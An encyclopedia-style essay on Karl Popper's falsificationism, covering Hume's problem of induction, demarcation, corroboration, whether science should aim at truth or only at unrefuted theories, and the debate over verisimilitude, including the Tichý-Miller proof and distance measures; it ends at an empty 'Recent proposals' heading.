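# Falsification and truth as standards for science

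## What problem was falsifiability meant to solve?

Falsificationism is an account of scientific method that the Austrian-British philosopher Karl Popper (1902–1994) developed in Vienna in the 1920s and 1930s. Its central claim is that evidence can show a scientific theory to be false but can never show it to be true, or even probable. On this account, scientists propose theories, deduce predictions from them and throw out the theories whose predictions fail. According to John Norton's *The Rise and Fall of Karl Popper's Anti-inductivism*, philosophers of science largely dismissed or ignored the proposal when it appeared. It later became popular among working scientists, many of whom have concluded from it that research should aim at what is "not false" rather than at truth.

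Popper meant falsifiability to solve two problems. In 1919, as a student, he began to ask what separates science from pseudo-science, a question he later named the problem of demarcation. In 1923 he took up the problem of induction, or whether observations can ever justify a general law. He recalled in *Science* (1957), a lecture he had given at Cambridge in 1953, that it took him some years to see how the two problems were connected. He concluded that people clung to induction largely because they thought it was what distinguished science, so anyone who gives up induction needs another account of what does.

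### Hume's problem

An inference is deductive if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are. For example, "all metals conduct electricity" and "copper is a metal" together imply that copper conducts electricity. Induction goes from observed cases to unobserved ones, so its conclusion can be false even when its premises are true. The statistician Stephen Senn (1991), in *Falsificationism and Clinical Trials*, uses the stock example of someone who has seen only white swans and concludes that all swans are white.

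"All swans are white" is a universal statement, one of the form "all As are Bs" or "no As are Bs". In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, the English version of a book he published in Vienna in 1934, Popper (1959) did not count "No human being now living is more than eight feet tall" as strictly universal, because it concerns a finite group and somebody with enough time could measure everyone in it. A law of nature covers an unlimited number of cases, at every place and time, so no one can check them all.

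The Scottish philosopher David Hume (1711–1776) asked what reason we have for drawing conclusions about things we haven't observed from things we have. Logic alone does not supply one, since we can suppose without contradiction that the next swan will be black, even if every swan seen so far has been white. The fact that inductions have usually worked does not supply one either, because inferring a method's future success from its past success is itself an induction. Hume wrote that arguments from experience cannot prove that the future will resemble the past, because "all these arguments are founded on the supposition of that resemblance".

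Popper recast this circle as a regress. Suppose we try to justify inductive inferences by adding a principle of induction, a general statement that lets us move from the observations to the law. The principle cannot be a truth of logic, or there would be no problem of induction, so it needs support from experience. But the principle is itself universal, so supporting it takes another induction, which needs a higher-order principle, and so on without end. Popper thought that calling the law only probable didn't help, since whatever principle makes it probable needs a justification too.

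Senn sets out the resulting difficulty as three statements, each plausible by itself:

1. Scientists acquire scientific knowledge by rational means only.
2. They need induction to acquire it.
3. Induction is not rational.

Three claims cannot all be true: science proceeds only by rational means, science cannot proceed without induction, and induction is not rational. ("Rational" here means defensible by reason.) The first two together imply that induction is rational, which contradicts the third. Most philosophers since Hume have denied either that science is wholly rational or that induction is irrational. Hume did a little of both. He granted that induction has no logical warrant and held that people cannot help relying on it. As Senn observes, practising scientists will not much like giving up the rationality of science. Hume's argument, however, makes it hard to defend the rationality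 of induction.

Popper denied the second statement. He argued that science does not need induction because scientists never have to infer a theory from their observations. They only need to be able to use observations to reject theories. Norton describes how Popper's contemporaries Bertrand Russell and Hans Reichenbach revived Hume's argument in the early twentieth century and accepted it, but looked for ways to keep induction anyway. Reichenbach argued that we may as well use induction, because if any method can find truths about the future, induction will. Norton thinks Popper's response was more rigorous but failed because science is thoroughly inductive. That objection is about how scientists actually reason, and it does not affect the logic of Popper's response.

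### One black swan

The move depends on a difference between two inferences. This one tries to climb from observations to a law:

- Swan 1 is white, swan 2 is white, and so on up to swan *n*.
- Therefore all swans are white.

However large *n* is, the premises can be true and the conclusion false, because the law also covers swans that nobody has looked at. Now take a single observation that goes the other way:

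- If all swans are white, then this swan is white.
- This swan is not white.
- Therefore not all swans are white.

This inference is deductively valid, so anyone who accepts both premises must accept the conclusion, without having to assume that the future will resemble the past. Logicians call the pattern *modus tollens*. If *t* is a theory and *p* is a prediction that follows from it, the general form is "if *t* then *p*; not *p*; therefore not *t*." A successful prediction does not prove the theory in the same way. "If *t* then *p*; *p*; therefore *t*" is a fallacy, because false theories also have many true consequences.

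(In real cases *t* has to include more than the theory, because a prediction also depends on statements about the particular situation. What exactly a failed prediction then shows to be false is a harder question than the swans suggest.)

The asymmetry lets Popper resolve the conflict Hume had left. In the Cambridge lecture, he states that conflict a little differently from Senn, as a clash between three principles. Observation cannot justify a law, because a law goes beyond any finite set of observations; science uses laws all the time; and only observation and experiment may decide whether science accepts or rejects a statement. These principles clash only if accepting a law means having established it. If acceptance is tentative, observation can still decide, because a test can overturn the law. Popper called such statements "unilaterally decidable", meaning that experience can show them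 to be false but not true.

### The criterion of 1934

If laws can be refuted but never verified, a definition of science that requires verification excludes them. Popper therefore required refutability instead, writing in *A Survey of Some Fundamental Problems*, the opening chapter of his 1934 book, that "it must be possible for an empirical scientific system to be refuted by experience". "It will rain here tomorrow" meets this requirement, but "It will rain or not rain here tomorrow" does not, because no weather could contradict it.

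Later in the book, Popper defined falsifiability more exactly. He called a statement "basic" if it reports that a certain kind of thing or event occurs at a certain place and time, for instance that there is a black swan on this lake today. A theory is falsifiable if at least one possible basic statement contradicts it. The basic statements that contradict a theory are its potential falsifiers, and none of them has to be true for the theory to be falsifiable.

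A law therefore amounts to a prohibition. The conservation of energy, for example, is equivalent to "there is no perpetual motion machine". The more a theory forbids, the more information it gives us about the world. A forecast of rain tomorrow afternoon is easier to refute than a forecast of rain tomorrow, and also more informative. This was Popper's answer to the complaint that science is supposed to give positive information and so should not have to meet a purely negative requirement.

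More awkwardly, Popper's criterion implies that an isolated claim that something exists is not empirical. Unlike a law, "There are white ravens" could be verified by one observation but never refuted, because nobody can search the whole of space and time. Yet scientists do look for things whose existence they suspect. Popper replied that they seldom look on the strength of a bare existence claim. Attempts to find element 72, now called hafnium, failed until Niels Bohr deduced several of its properties from his theory of the atom, which was universal and testable. The reply works for hafnium, but it shifts the question from single sentences to whole systems of them. Popper was content with that, since he offered the criterion as a convention. He admitted that value judgments had guided his choice, and asked readers to judge the criterion by how well it cleared up other problems.

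### Falsifiable and falsified

Falsifiability is a logical property that a theory has or lacks before anyone does an experiment. Falsification is a verdict that scientists reach in practice. "All swans are white" was falsifiable even when every known swan was white. It would be falsifiable even if it were true, although nobody could then correctly falsify it.

Popper held that a few stray observations will hardly lead scientists to reject a theory, and that they should reject it only if they discover a reproducible effect that contradicts it. A low-level hypothesis describing the effect must itself stand up to testing. A report of a family of white ravens at the New York zoo would be enough to refute "all ravens are black", because other people could go and check. Someone must still decide to accept the report. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he compared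 this decision to a jury's verdict, which follows rules and rests on evidence but may still be wrong, and which a later court can overturn.

Some critics have concluded that falsifying a law is as impossible as verifying one. Popper replied that this confuses whether observations are reliable with what follows from them if they are true. Observers do make mistakes, and he pointed out that most people who dissected hearts before William Harvey saw what they expected to see. But if an observation statement is true, it can contradict a law, while no number of true observation statements can entail one. This seems right, but it establishes only a logical asymmetry, and any actual refutation is still as fallible as the observation behind it.

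### Adler and Einstein

Popper's criterion came out of his student years in Vienna after the First World War, when the city was full of new theories and he was struck by how differently they related to evidence. He knew the psychologist Alfred Adler, who explained behaviour by feelings of inferiority, and had helped with Adler's social work among children in the working-class districts. Popper recounts in the Cambridge lecture that in 1919 he described to Adler a case that did not seem to fit the theory. Adler at once analysed it in terms of inferiority feelings, without having seen the child. When Popper asked how he could be so sure, Adler cited his "thousandfold experience", and Popper replied that this new case had presumably made it thousand-and-one-fold.

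The way Adler had accumulated his cases bothered Popper. If Adler had read each earlier case in the light of his theory and then counted it in the theory's favour, a thousand cases showed only that cases could be read that way. Popper illustrated this with two men, one who pushes a child into the water to drown it and one who gives his life trying to save the child. Adler could say that the first man felt inferior and needed to prove that he dared to commit a crime, and that the second felt inferior and needed to prove that he dared to attempt a rescue. Sigmund Freud's psychoanalysis could explain both men too, the first by repression and the second by sublimation (the redirection of a drive towards something socially valued). Popper could think of no human behaviour that either theory could not explain, which their admirers saw as a strength.

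Albert Einstein's theory of gravitation, by contrast, implied that the sun attracts light, so stars close to the sun in the sky should appear slightly shifted away from it. The sun's glare normally hides such stars, but during a total eclipse astronomers can photograph them and compare the plate with one of the same stars taken at night. Arthur Eddington's expedition did this in 1919 and found the shift. The prediction was risky because the photographs might have shown no shift, in which case, Popper said, the theory would have been "simply refuted". He admitted in a footnote that he had simplified the story slightly, since about half the effect also follows from classical physics if one treats light as a stream of particles. So the size of the shift mattered as well as its existence, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* describes the eclipse as a crucial experiment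 between two theories that predicted different amounts.

The anecdote is weak evidence about Adler. Popper told it more than thirty years later, and his failure to think of any behaviour that would contradict the theory does not prove that there is none. He makes a better argument in another footnote. There he asks what clinical response an analyst would accept as evidence against psychoanalysis as a whole, not just against one diagnosis, and whether analysts had ever agreed on such a response beforehand. That puts the burden on the theory's defenders, who could meet it by naming such a response.

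### Corroboration

Eddington's result did not prove Einstein's theory, but it did corroborate it, in Popper's term. Popper called a theory corroborated when it has survived severe tests, meaning tests that it would probably have failed if it were false. It is not enough that nobody has refuted the theory, since anyone can invent any number of theories that fit the known facts. The number of favourable cases does not decide the matter either. Popper judged Robert Millikan's value for the charge of the electron to be better corroborated than "all crows are black", even though people have seen a great many black crows and have measured the charge far less often, because a precise number runs a greater risk of being wrong. Corroboration describes only how a theory has performed so far. It does not make the theory true or more probable, and whether it gives anyone a reason to rely on the theory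 in future is much disputed. Popper chose the word because it was neutral. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap had translated his German term as "confirmation", and Popper accepted this for a time, but he came to regret it when Carnap and others began to use "degree of confirmation" as another name for probability.

### What the criterion sorts

In 1919, Popper wanted to distinguish science from pseudo-science, not true theories from false ones. The eclipse result thrilled him and his friends, but he recalled that few of them would have said they believed Einstein's theory. He also thought that science often errs and that pseudo-science may stumble on the truth. For example, "All swans are white" is false but scientific in form, while Adler and Freud, in his opinion, had seen some important things correctly but had not yet put them in a testable form.

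Popper meant falsifiability to separate scientific statements from other meaningful ones, not sense from nonsense. The Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers and scientists who wanted to rid philosophy of metaphysics, had held that a statement has meaning only if observation could in principle verify it. Popper objected that this would make the laws of physics meaningless along with the metaphysics. From the start, readers, including members of the Circle, took falsifiability for a rival test of meaning, which would have been absurd. "All swans are white" is falsifiable and its denial, "somewhere there is a swan that is not white", is not, yet if a statement makes sense then so does its denial. A theory can also become falsifiable or stop being so. Ancient speculation about atoms was untestable for centuries but still helped physics along. In Popper's telling, Marx's theory of history began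 with testable predictions, but when they failed, its followers reinterpreted both theory and evidence until nothing could count against it.

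## Should science aim at truth, or only at what has not been shown false?

Falsifiability tells scientists which theories they can test, but not what they should hope to gain by testing them. Many have drawn a modest conclusion from Popper, which runs roughly like this:

1. No number of successful tests can establish a universal law.
2. Science should have a standard that scientists can actually meet.
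3. Tests can expose a law as false.
4. So science should look for theories that are not false, rather than for true ones.

In *The Character of Physical Law*, the physicist Richard Feynman (1965) came close to saying that science should aim only at what has not been shown false. He described the search for a new law as guessing it, computing what the guess implies, and comparing the result with experiment. A guess that disagrees with experiment is wrong. A guess that agrees every time is "simply not proved wrong", because a later experiment may still contradict it. "We never are definitely right," Feynman concluded, "we can only be sure we are wrong." Newton's law of gravitation, for example, passed its tests for well over a century before astronomers noticed a small error in its prediction of Mercury's orbit.

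A 2017 *eLife* essay, *How should novelty be valued in science?*, calls it a mantra among scientists that hypotheses can never be proved, only disproved. This idea is easy to trace to Popper, who wrote of a theory that has just passed a test that "we have found no reason to discard it" (quoted in *Falsification and experimental psychology*). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the cosmologist Hermann Bondi declared that Popper had said all there is to say about scientific method. In *The truth about science* (2005), the philosopher Peter Lipton remarked that if practising scientists have time for any philosopher of science, it is usually Popper, mainly because he gives them advice they can follow.

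Few scientists accept the argument in its pure form. Feynman himself told a believer in flying saucers that they were very unlikely, though he could not prove them impossible, and added that it is scientific to say what is more and less likely. The *eLife* essay concedes that most scientists let evidence count for a hypothesis as well as against it. Still, the argument deserves an answer on its own terms, since each premise looks reasonable.

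### What "not false" could mean

In ordinary two-valued logic, every statement is either true or false, but not both, so a law that is not false is true. Read literally, the argument that scientists should look for laws that are not false tells them to look for true laws. Its premise that no test can establish that a law is true also counts against its conclusion. If no test can establish that all swans are white, no test can establish that "all swans are white" is not false, because the two claims are equivalent.

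The astronomer Coryn Bailer-Jones argues in *Why science is not really about falsification* that every model is an approximation and therefore false at some level. A standard model of a gas treats it as a collection of particles that have no volume and do not interact. No real gas is like that, but the model is very accurate in some conditions. If scientists rejected every model that is literally false, they would have to reject this one and Newton's law of gravitation. Bailer-Jones prefers to treat "true" and "false" as the two ends of a scale of accuracy, and to ask which of the available models explains the data best. An essay on Big Think similarly argues that science has no absolute truths, only approximate ones. Approximate truth may be a better standard than "not false", but it requires some account of how one false theory can be closer to the truth than another.

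The remaining reading is "unrefuted", meaning that nobody has yet shown the theory to be false. On this reading, the second premise gives the argument some support, because scientists can find out whether anyone has refuted a theory but not whether it is true. Refutations are fallible too, which is why the biologist Jerry Coyne, on the blog Why Evolution Is True (2017), called the usual slogan too glib. Scientists can therefore establish only that a theory has no accepted refutation at present.

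An unrefuted theory can be far from true. Newton's law was unrefuted in 1800, but it was no truer then than it is today. Two statements can also both be unrefuted even though they contradict each other. For example, nobody has refuted the claim that the number of herring in the Atlantic at noon yesterday was even, or the claim that it was odd. Similarly, Lipton points out that however much data scientists have, there are always incompatible theories that would have fitted it equally well. Someone who accepted everything unrefuted would therefore accept many contradictions.

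### Cheap ways to stay unrefuted

The safest theory is one that says very little. Probability theory makes this precise: for any two statements *a* and *b*,

P(*a* and *b*) ≤ P(*a*).

Adding a claim to a theory can never make the theory more likely to be true, and usually makes it less likely. If the chance of rain tomorrow is 30 per cent, the chance of rain with hail is at most 30 per cent, while the chance that it will either rain or not rain is 100 per cent. So a scientist who wanted only to avoid error should claim as little as possible, ideally nothing.

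Popper took the opposite view. In *Conjectures and Refutations* (1963), he wrote that science aims at "more than mere truth". It aims at interesting truth, which is hard to come by and explains a lot. He therefore asked for bold theories, which forbid a lot and so have high content. Such theories are easier to refute, but he thought this an advantage, because scientists learn something when they discover that a bold conjecture is false. Nicholas Maxwell's *A Critique of Popper's Views on Scientific Method* (1972) sums up the resulting rule: the best theory at any given time is the one that both has the highest content and has best stood up to attempts to refute it.

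Vagueness also protects a theory from being shown false, as Popper complained of Adler's psychology. Feynman discussed a theory that could explain a man's hatred of his mother by either too little love or too much, and wanted its proponents to specify in advance how much is too little and how much is too much. He admitted that physicists could be just as vague about their approximate symmetries. They were pleased when a prediction came out well, but when one came out badly they decided that the case must be especially sensitive to the symmetry's failure. He thought a new subject had to begin this way. That seems a fair qualification to the demand for boldness, as long as the theory becomes more definite later.

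A precise theory can also remain unrefuted because nobody has bothered to test it. David Miller's *Critical Rationalism in Theory and Practice* (2007) gives the example of a proposal to treat a headache with mackerel and marmalade macaroons, though he suspects that biochemistry already rules them out. Popper's demand for content would not exclude the claim that "these macaroons always cure headaches", because it rules out many possible outcomes. In another paper, *The Objectives of Science* (2007), Miller endorses Popper's further requirement that a hypothesis should be an attempt to solve a genuine problem. This is meant to exclude testable hypotheses "so idle and piffling" that no one will ever want to test them. But a headache is a genuine problem, so the macaroons seem to meet this requirement too. Rejecting them requires either a trial or some background knowledge.

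Norton (2025), in *Why Falsifiability does not Demarcate Science from Pseudoscience*, argues more generally that falsifiability is too easy a standard to meet. Two nineteenth-century writers, Samuel Rowbotham and Alex Gleason, maintained that the earth is a flat disc with the North Pole at its centre and a wall of ice around the rim. On such a disc, the southern tips of Africa and South America must be much further apart than they are on a globe, so any competent navigator could refute the theory. Dowsing, the supposed ability to detect underground water with a stick, is also testable, and a German ministry funded a trial with 500 dowsers in 1986. Creationists, accused of holding an untestable view, have replied that a realistic evolutionary pathway to the rotating motor that drives some bacteria would refute it. Norton thinks flat-earth theory plainly should not count as refuted science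 on a par with Newton's physics, because Newton's theory agreed with the evidence available when he proposed it, while the flat earth contradicted evidence that people had had for centuries.

The complaint shows that being falsifiable does little to recommend a theory. But Popper did not claim otherwise, and he can distinguish these two cases without appealing to positive support. The flat earth was already refuted when Rowbotham took it up, whereas Newton's theory went on to survive severe tests. The problem for a standard of "falsifiable and unrefuted" is new cases, like the macaroons, which have no test record.

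### Three aims

The argument for "not false" assumes that science must aim either at truth or at something less. But "aiming at truth" can mean more than one thing. A scientist might want any of the following:

- to certify truths, which means having true theories together with adequate grounds for declaring them true;
- to find truths, whether or not anyone can ever certify them;
- to hold only unrefuted theories.

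The physicist Steven Weinberg seems to have had certified truths in mind when he called the consensus on a scientific theory "culture-free and permanent", a remark that Scientific American quotes to reject it. If no test can establish a universal law, nobody can certify one. But scientists can still aim to find true laws, because a law can be true without anyone having established it. To rule out that aim too, the second premise would have to say that scientists must be able to tell when they have met their standard. That is a much stronger demand, and people regularly pursue aims that don't meet it. For example, someone who makes a will wants their children to prosper after their death, but will never find out whether they did.

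In 1800, no one had refuted Newton's law of gravitation, so a physicist who wanted only unrefuted theories could be satisfied with it. A physicist who wanted a true theory had failed, because the law is not true, but had no way of knowing that. The two aims can also lead to different decisions. Feynman recalled that when physicists guessed the law for the decay of the neutron, their equation disagreed with the experiments, and the experiments turned out to be wrong. "You need courage", he said, to stand by an equation in that situation. A physicist who wanted only to avoid theories with an accepted refutation would have dropped the equation, but one who wanted the true law had a reason to ask whether the experiments were wrong.

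Popper held that scientists seek objective truth, which he distinguished sharply from certainty in a 1982 lecture quoted by The Marginalian (2017). In *Realism and the Aim of Science* (1983), written mostly in the 1950s, he said that "absolute truth" remains "our aim" and that almost all criticism of a theory is an attempt to show that it is not true. He called truth a regulative idea, meaning a standard that we may fall short of. He gave up looking for positive reasons to think a theory true and looked instead for critical reasons to think it false. He said that discussion cannot as a rule tell a true theory from a false one, but it can sometimes tell a false theory from "one which may be true". Lipton explains why this is enough for a choice between two rivals. If tests have refuted only one, only the other can still be true, so a person who wants the truth should prefer it. *Popperian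 ecology is a delusion* (2024) quotes Popper as saying that by the "fitness" of a theory he meant truth as well as usefulness.

Popper used Einstein as an example. He said that Einstein never believed special relativity was true, because it applied only to motion without acceleration. Einstein went on to develop general relativity, thought that it too was only an approximation, and spent almost forty years looking for something better. This is hard to explain if he was aiming only for an unrefuted theory, since general relativity was already unrefuted and, after the eclipse of 1919, well corroborated.

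### Is truth an idle aim?

If no result can ever give scientists a reason to think they have reached the truth, or even come closer to it, one may wonder why they should aim at it. Jonathan Lieberson raised this objection in a 1982 article on Popper in *The New York Review of Books*, and Miller, who had worked with Popper on *Realism and the Aim of Science*, wrote in to answer it.

Lieberson argued that Popper's method is pointless if science aims at truth, because Popper denied that the method could lead to any rational claim to the truth. Miller replied that critics like Lieberson keep asking for good reasons without ever saying what the reasons would be good for. Scientists test hypotheses to detect and remove false ones. They want to get rid of falsehoods and keep truths, which is different from wanting good reasons to think they have done so. Miller challenged critics to name any of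 the method's rules that was "unsuited to the business of sorting out what is true" from what is false.

Lieberson replied that he had asked whether the method allows anyone to claim the slightest progress, not whether it guarantees success. If a hypothesis is "as conjectural after any amount of testing" as it was before, he argued, then truth has no definite connection with the work scientists do to find it. He imagined Miller advising a scientist to test for as long as she liked and then guess, while warning her that the tests would never give her any evidence that she was getting closer to the truth, or even that her hypothesis was false.

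Miller would accept much of this. In *The Objectives of Science*, he compares the usual view of testing to academic tenure: a hypothesis enters science on probation and gains a permanent post by surviving tests. He considers this tenure empty because it does not protect the hypothesis from later refutation. He thinks we learn nothing when a hypothesis passes a test, but that the test is no more a waste of time than travel insurance is a waste of money when the trip goes well.

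Lieberson overstated his case when he said that testing has no definite connection with truth. If the observation reports that scientists accept are true, then every theory they reject for contradicting those reports is false. If they rejected theories by tossing a coin, they could reject a true one. Nobody can guarantee that the reports are true, but testing would serve the aim of truth if they were, and Miller needs to show only that.

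Miller's answer concerns only the theories scientists throw out. Scientific American describes the appealing story in which science steadily eliminates false theories until it arrives at true ones, as in Sherlock Holmes's maxim that whatever remains after eliminating the impossible must be the truth. The maxim works if Holmes has a complete list of suspects, but physicists have no complete list of possible theories. Feynman observed that there are infinitely many possible guesses, so refuting a hundred of them need not bring anyone closer to the right one. Miller's answer therefore explains why scientists who want truth should discard refuted theories, but not why they should expect the theories they keep to get any better.

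Popper claimed more than Miller did. In *Realism and the Aim of Science*, he says that scientists may have good critical reasons for thinking that they have made progress towards the truth, and even "some tentative reasons to believe" that a new theory is closer to it than the old one. This gives more point to aiming at truth, but Popper then has to explain what it means for a theory to be closer to the truth, and why a reason to believe that it is closer is not the kind of positive reason he had rejected.

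Maxwell pressed a more general version of the objection. He thought a theory of method should state an aim and a set of rules, and give some reason to think the rules serve that aim better than other rules would. If the aim is only to put forward and reject theories in the way Popper prescribes, the rules need no defence, but then there is no reason to value the resulting theories. Any more ambitious aim brings back the question of why these rules serve it. Maxwell imagined a stagnant research programme, whose supporters keep adding assumptions to save it, and a rival that makes striking new predictions that come out right. Popper's rules favour the rival, but Popper gave no reason to rule out Maxwell's suggestion that the universe may be such that the programmes that succeed in this way lead us deeper into error, while the stagnant one contains the beginnings of the truth.

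A follower of Popper can reply that the value of the rules is a conjecture, which anyone can criticise. Maxwell considered this reply and thought it left Popper with no reason to prefer one conjecture about the rules to another. He seems right, but it is less clear that anyone else is better off. Maxwell proposed that science seeks explanatory truth, and he granted that science disregards the possibility that the truth is not explanatory, although we have no good reason to suppose that it is explanatory. So he too ended with an assumption he could not support. His perverse universe is a problem for every method that prefers successful theories, including those that count success as evidence of truth.

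### Truth about what can be observed

Science could also aim at truth only about what can be observed. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen argued for this view in 1980 and called it constructive empiricism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructive Empiricism*, he held that science aims only at empirically adequate theories, meaning theories whose claims about observable things and events are true. Accepting a theory about electrons then means believing what it implies about things people can observe, such as instrument readings. The theory's other claims are also true or false, but as Lipton puts it, on this view "we just do not care which". Van Fraassen contrasted his view with scientific realism, on which science aims at "a literally true story of what the world is like" and accepting a theory means believing it.

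Two theories can agree about everything observable but disagree about what cannot be observed, so no observation can decide between them. Van Fraassen's proposal that science needs only empirical adequacy helps here, because scientists would not have to decide which theory is true.

Aiming at empirical adequacy does not help with the problem of universal laws, because many observable things have never been observed. Swans are observable, so "all swans are white" is empirically adequate only if it is true, and a black swan on a lake that no one ever visits would make it inadequate. Newton's law of gravitation had not been refuted by 1800, but it was already empirically inadequate because Mercury was straying from the predicted path. Anyone who gave up on truth because no test can establish a universal law would have to give up on empirical adequacy for the same reason.

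Some philosophers have narrowed the aim further, to truth about whatever people actually observe, past, present or future. A theory then need not be right about the swan on the unvisited lake, but it must still be right about next year's observations, which nobody can check today. Scientists could know they had met the aim only if it were limited to observations already made. Feynman thought a theory confined to those would be useless, saying that science "is no good if it only tells you what just went on". Newton's law was worth having because people could try it on things it was not designed for, such as the earth's pull on the moon and the forces that hold galaxies together.

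## Can one false theory be closer to the truth than another?

The solar system has eight planets. It is wrong to say that it has nine or nine billion, but nine is a much better answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truthlikeness* (2001) uses this example to introduce the idea that some falsehoods are closer to the truth than others. Popper called this closeness verisimilitude.

Falsificationists need the idea that one false theory can be closer to the truth than another to explain how science makes progress. If Einstein was right that general relativity is only an approximation, then both it and Newton's theory are false, and the standard of being "not false" favors neither. Yet hardly anyone thinks physics gained nothing when general relativity replaced Newton's theory. Johansson's *In Defense of the Notion of Truthlikeness* (2016) quotes Popper as wanting to be able to say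 "with a good conscience" that Einstein's theory, though perhaps not true, is "a better approximation to truth than Newton's".

### Popper's definition

In *Conjectures and Refutations*, Popper defined verisimilitude by looking at what follows from a theory. Even a false theory has true consequences. For example, "there are nine planets" implies "there are more than five planets", which is true. Theory B is closer to the truth than theory A if it meets three conditions:

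- B has all of A's true consequences.
- B has no false consequence that A lacks.
- B has a true consequence that A lacks, or A has a false consequence that B lacks.

The definition works well for true theories. If today is hot and rainy, "it is hot and rainy" is closer to the truth than "it is hot", because it implies everything that "it is hot" implies and more. The definition also distinguishes closeness to the truth from probability. "It is hot or it is not hot" is certain but uninformative, so it ranks below every informative truth.

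### The proof of 1974

Pavel Tichý and David Miller independently proved that no false theory can meet Popper's conditions for being closer to the truth than any other theory. *Why Popper's definition of truthlikeness fails* (Oddie and Cevolani, 2022) presents the proof in two halves.

Suppose today is hot, rainy and windy. Theory A is that it is cold, dry and still, and theory B is that it is cold, rainy and windy. B is right about two of the three conditions and A about none, so B ought to be closer to the truth.

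B has a true consequence that A lacks, "it is rainy". But B also implies the falsehood "it is cold", so it implies "it is cold and rainy", which is false too. A does not imply that statement, because A implies that it is dry. So B has a false consequence that A lacks, which violates Popper's second condition.

If a false theory B has a true consequence *t* that A lacks, it also has a false consequence that A lacks. Since B is false, it has some false consequence *f*, so it also implies "*f* and *t*", which is false because *f* is. A cannot imply "*f* and *t*", because it would then imply *t*.

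B avoids A's false consequence "it is dry", but it also lacks one of A's true consequences, which breaks Popper's first condition. That consequence is "if it is cold, then it is dry". In standard logic, such a statement is false only if the "if" part is true and the "then" part is false. Since it is not cold, the statement is true. A implies it, because according to A it is dry. B does not, because according to B it is cold and rainy.

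In general, suppose that A has a false consequence *g* that B lacks, and let *f* again be a false consequence of B. Then "if *f* then *g*" is true, because *f* is false, and A implies it, because A implies *g*. B cannot imply it, because B implies *f* and would then imply *g* as well. Popper's third condition requires the theory closer to the truth to gain a truth or lose a falsehood, but a false theory cannot do either without breaking another of his conditions. By this definition, Newton's law is also no closer to the truth than a tautology such as "it is hot or it is not hot".

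A natural complaint is that "it is cold and rainy" should not count as a new mistake, since B is wrong only about the temperature. Some philosophers have therefore tried to count only a theory's relevant consequences, which requires a rule for what is relevant. Popper was tempted to count only true consequences, but that makes it too easy to improve a false theory. "There are nine planets, all made of green cheese" would count as closer to the truth than "there are nine planets", because it has extra true consequences such as "either there are eight planets or all the planets are made of green cheese".

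Popper eventually said that he did not need a precise definition of closeness to the truth, a reaction the philosopher Jesús Zamora Bonilla calls disappointing in Mapping Ignorance's *Closer to the truth (2)* (2025). Johansson also defends an informal notion. Nobody needs a definition to see that nine planets is a better answer than nine billion. Still, it is reasonable to ask for some assurance that the informal notion is coherent, because Popper's definition also looked sensible before it turned out that no false theory could satisfy it.

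### Counting mistakes

Tichý and the philosopher Risto Hilpinen proposed to measure closeness by comparing possible states of the world. In the weather example there are eight possible states, since it can be hot or cold, rainy or dry, and windy or still. The distance between a possible state and the actual one is the number of features on which they differ. Most claims leave several states open, and one simple measure takes the average distance of those states. "Cold and dry", for instance, leaves open a windy day, which is wrong about two features, and a still day, which is wrong about three, so its average distance is 2.5. If it is actually hot, rainy and windy, the measure gives these results:

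| Claim | True or false | Average distance from the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Hot, rainy and windy | True | 0 |
| Hot and rainy | True | 0.5 |
| Cold, rainy and windy | False | 1 |
| Hot or cold | True | 1.5 |
| Cold, dry and windy | False | 2 |
| Cold and dry | False | 2.5 |
| Cold, dry and still | False | 3 |

This measure ranks false claims in the order one would expect, and an informative falsehood can rank closer to the truth than an empty truth. But it conflicts with Popper's view that the more informative of two truths must be closer to the whole truth. "Hot or dry" is true and more informative than "hot, dry or windy", but its average distance from the truth is 1.5, against about 1.43 for the weaker claim.

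The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy offers a good argument against him. Compare "there are 9 planets, or between 10 and 20" with "there are 9 planets, or exactly 20". There are 8 planets, so both claims are false. The second is more informative but seems further from the truth, because it rules out 10 to 19 and keeps 20, the furthest possibility. Now replace 9 with 8 in both claims, which makes them true. It would be strange if narrowing "between 10 and 20" to "exactly 20" now brought the claim closer to the truth.

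Ilkka Niiniluoto, a Finnish philosopher, kept Popper's principle for truths by using a different formula. He took the average of two numbers, the distance of the nearest state a claim leaves open and the sum of the distances of all such states. "Cold and dry" then scores (2 + 5)/2 = 3.5, while "cold, dry and still" scores (3 + 3)/2 = 3. So adding a third mistake to a claim with two brings it closer to the truth. No formula can satisfy everyone. *The content, consequence and likeness approaches to verisimilitude* (Oddie, 2013) proves that combining a strong version of the distance approach with the demands of either the content approach or the consequence approach leads back to the defect in Popper's definition.

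### Miller's objection

Miller objected that the number of mistakes a theory makes depends on the language in which one states it. Call a day "Minnesotan" if it is hot and rainy or cold and dry, and "Arizonan" if it is hot and windy or cold and still. Anyone who knows whether a day is hot, Minnesotan and Arizonan can work out whether it is rainy and windy, and the other way round. But the two vocabularies give different counts:

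| Usual description | New description | Mistakes in usual words | Mistakes in new words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hot, rainy, windy (the truth) | Hot, Minnesotan, Arizonan | 0 | 0 |
| Cold, rainy, windy | Cold, not Minnesotan, not Arizonan | 1 | 3 |
| Cold, dry, windy | Cold, Minnesotan, not Arizonan | 2 | 2 |
| Cold, dry, still | Cold, Minnesotan, Arizonan | 3 | 1 |

The theories are false in both languages, but switching languages reverses their order of closeness to the truth. Objecting that "Minnesotan" is an artificial word built out of "hot" and "rainy" does not help, because a speaker of the new language could define "rainy" as "both hot and Minnesotan, or neither".

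One reply is that only some words pick out real divisions in nature. The philosopher David Armstrong thought that developed science would tell us which properties are real, and a defender of distance measures can count mistakes about those. This seems the most promising reply, but it makes closeness to the truth harder to judge. Someone who learns that it is rainy can conclude that "cold, rainy, windy" is closer to the truth than "cold, dry, windy" only if they also know that "rainy" is one of the right words to count with. Scientists would need evidence about which properties are real as well as about the weather.

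Tichý replied instead that the two languages describe different possibilities. On his view, a possibility's identity depends partly on which other possibilities lie next to it, and the two languages arrange them differently. This removes the contradiction but has a serious drawback. Physicists can formulate classical mechanics in terms of mass and position or of mass and momentum, and normally regard these as versions of one theory. Tichý's reply suggests they may be different theories, whose distances from the truth nobody can compare.

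### Recent proposals

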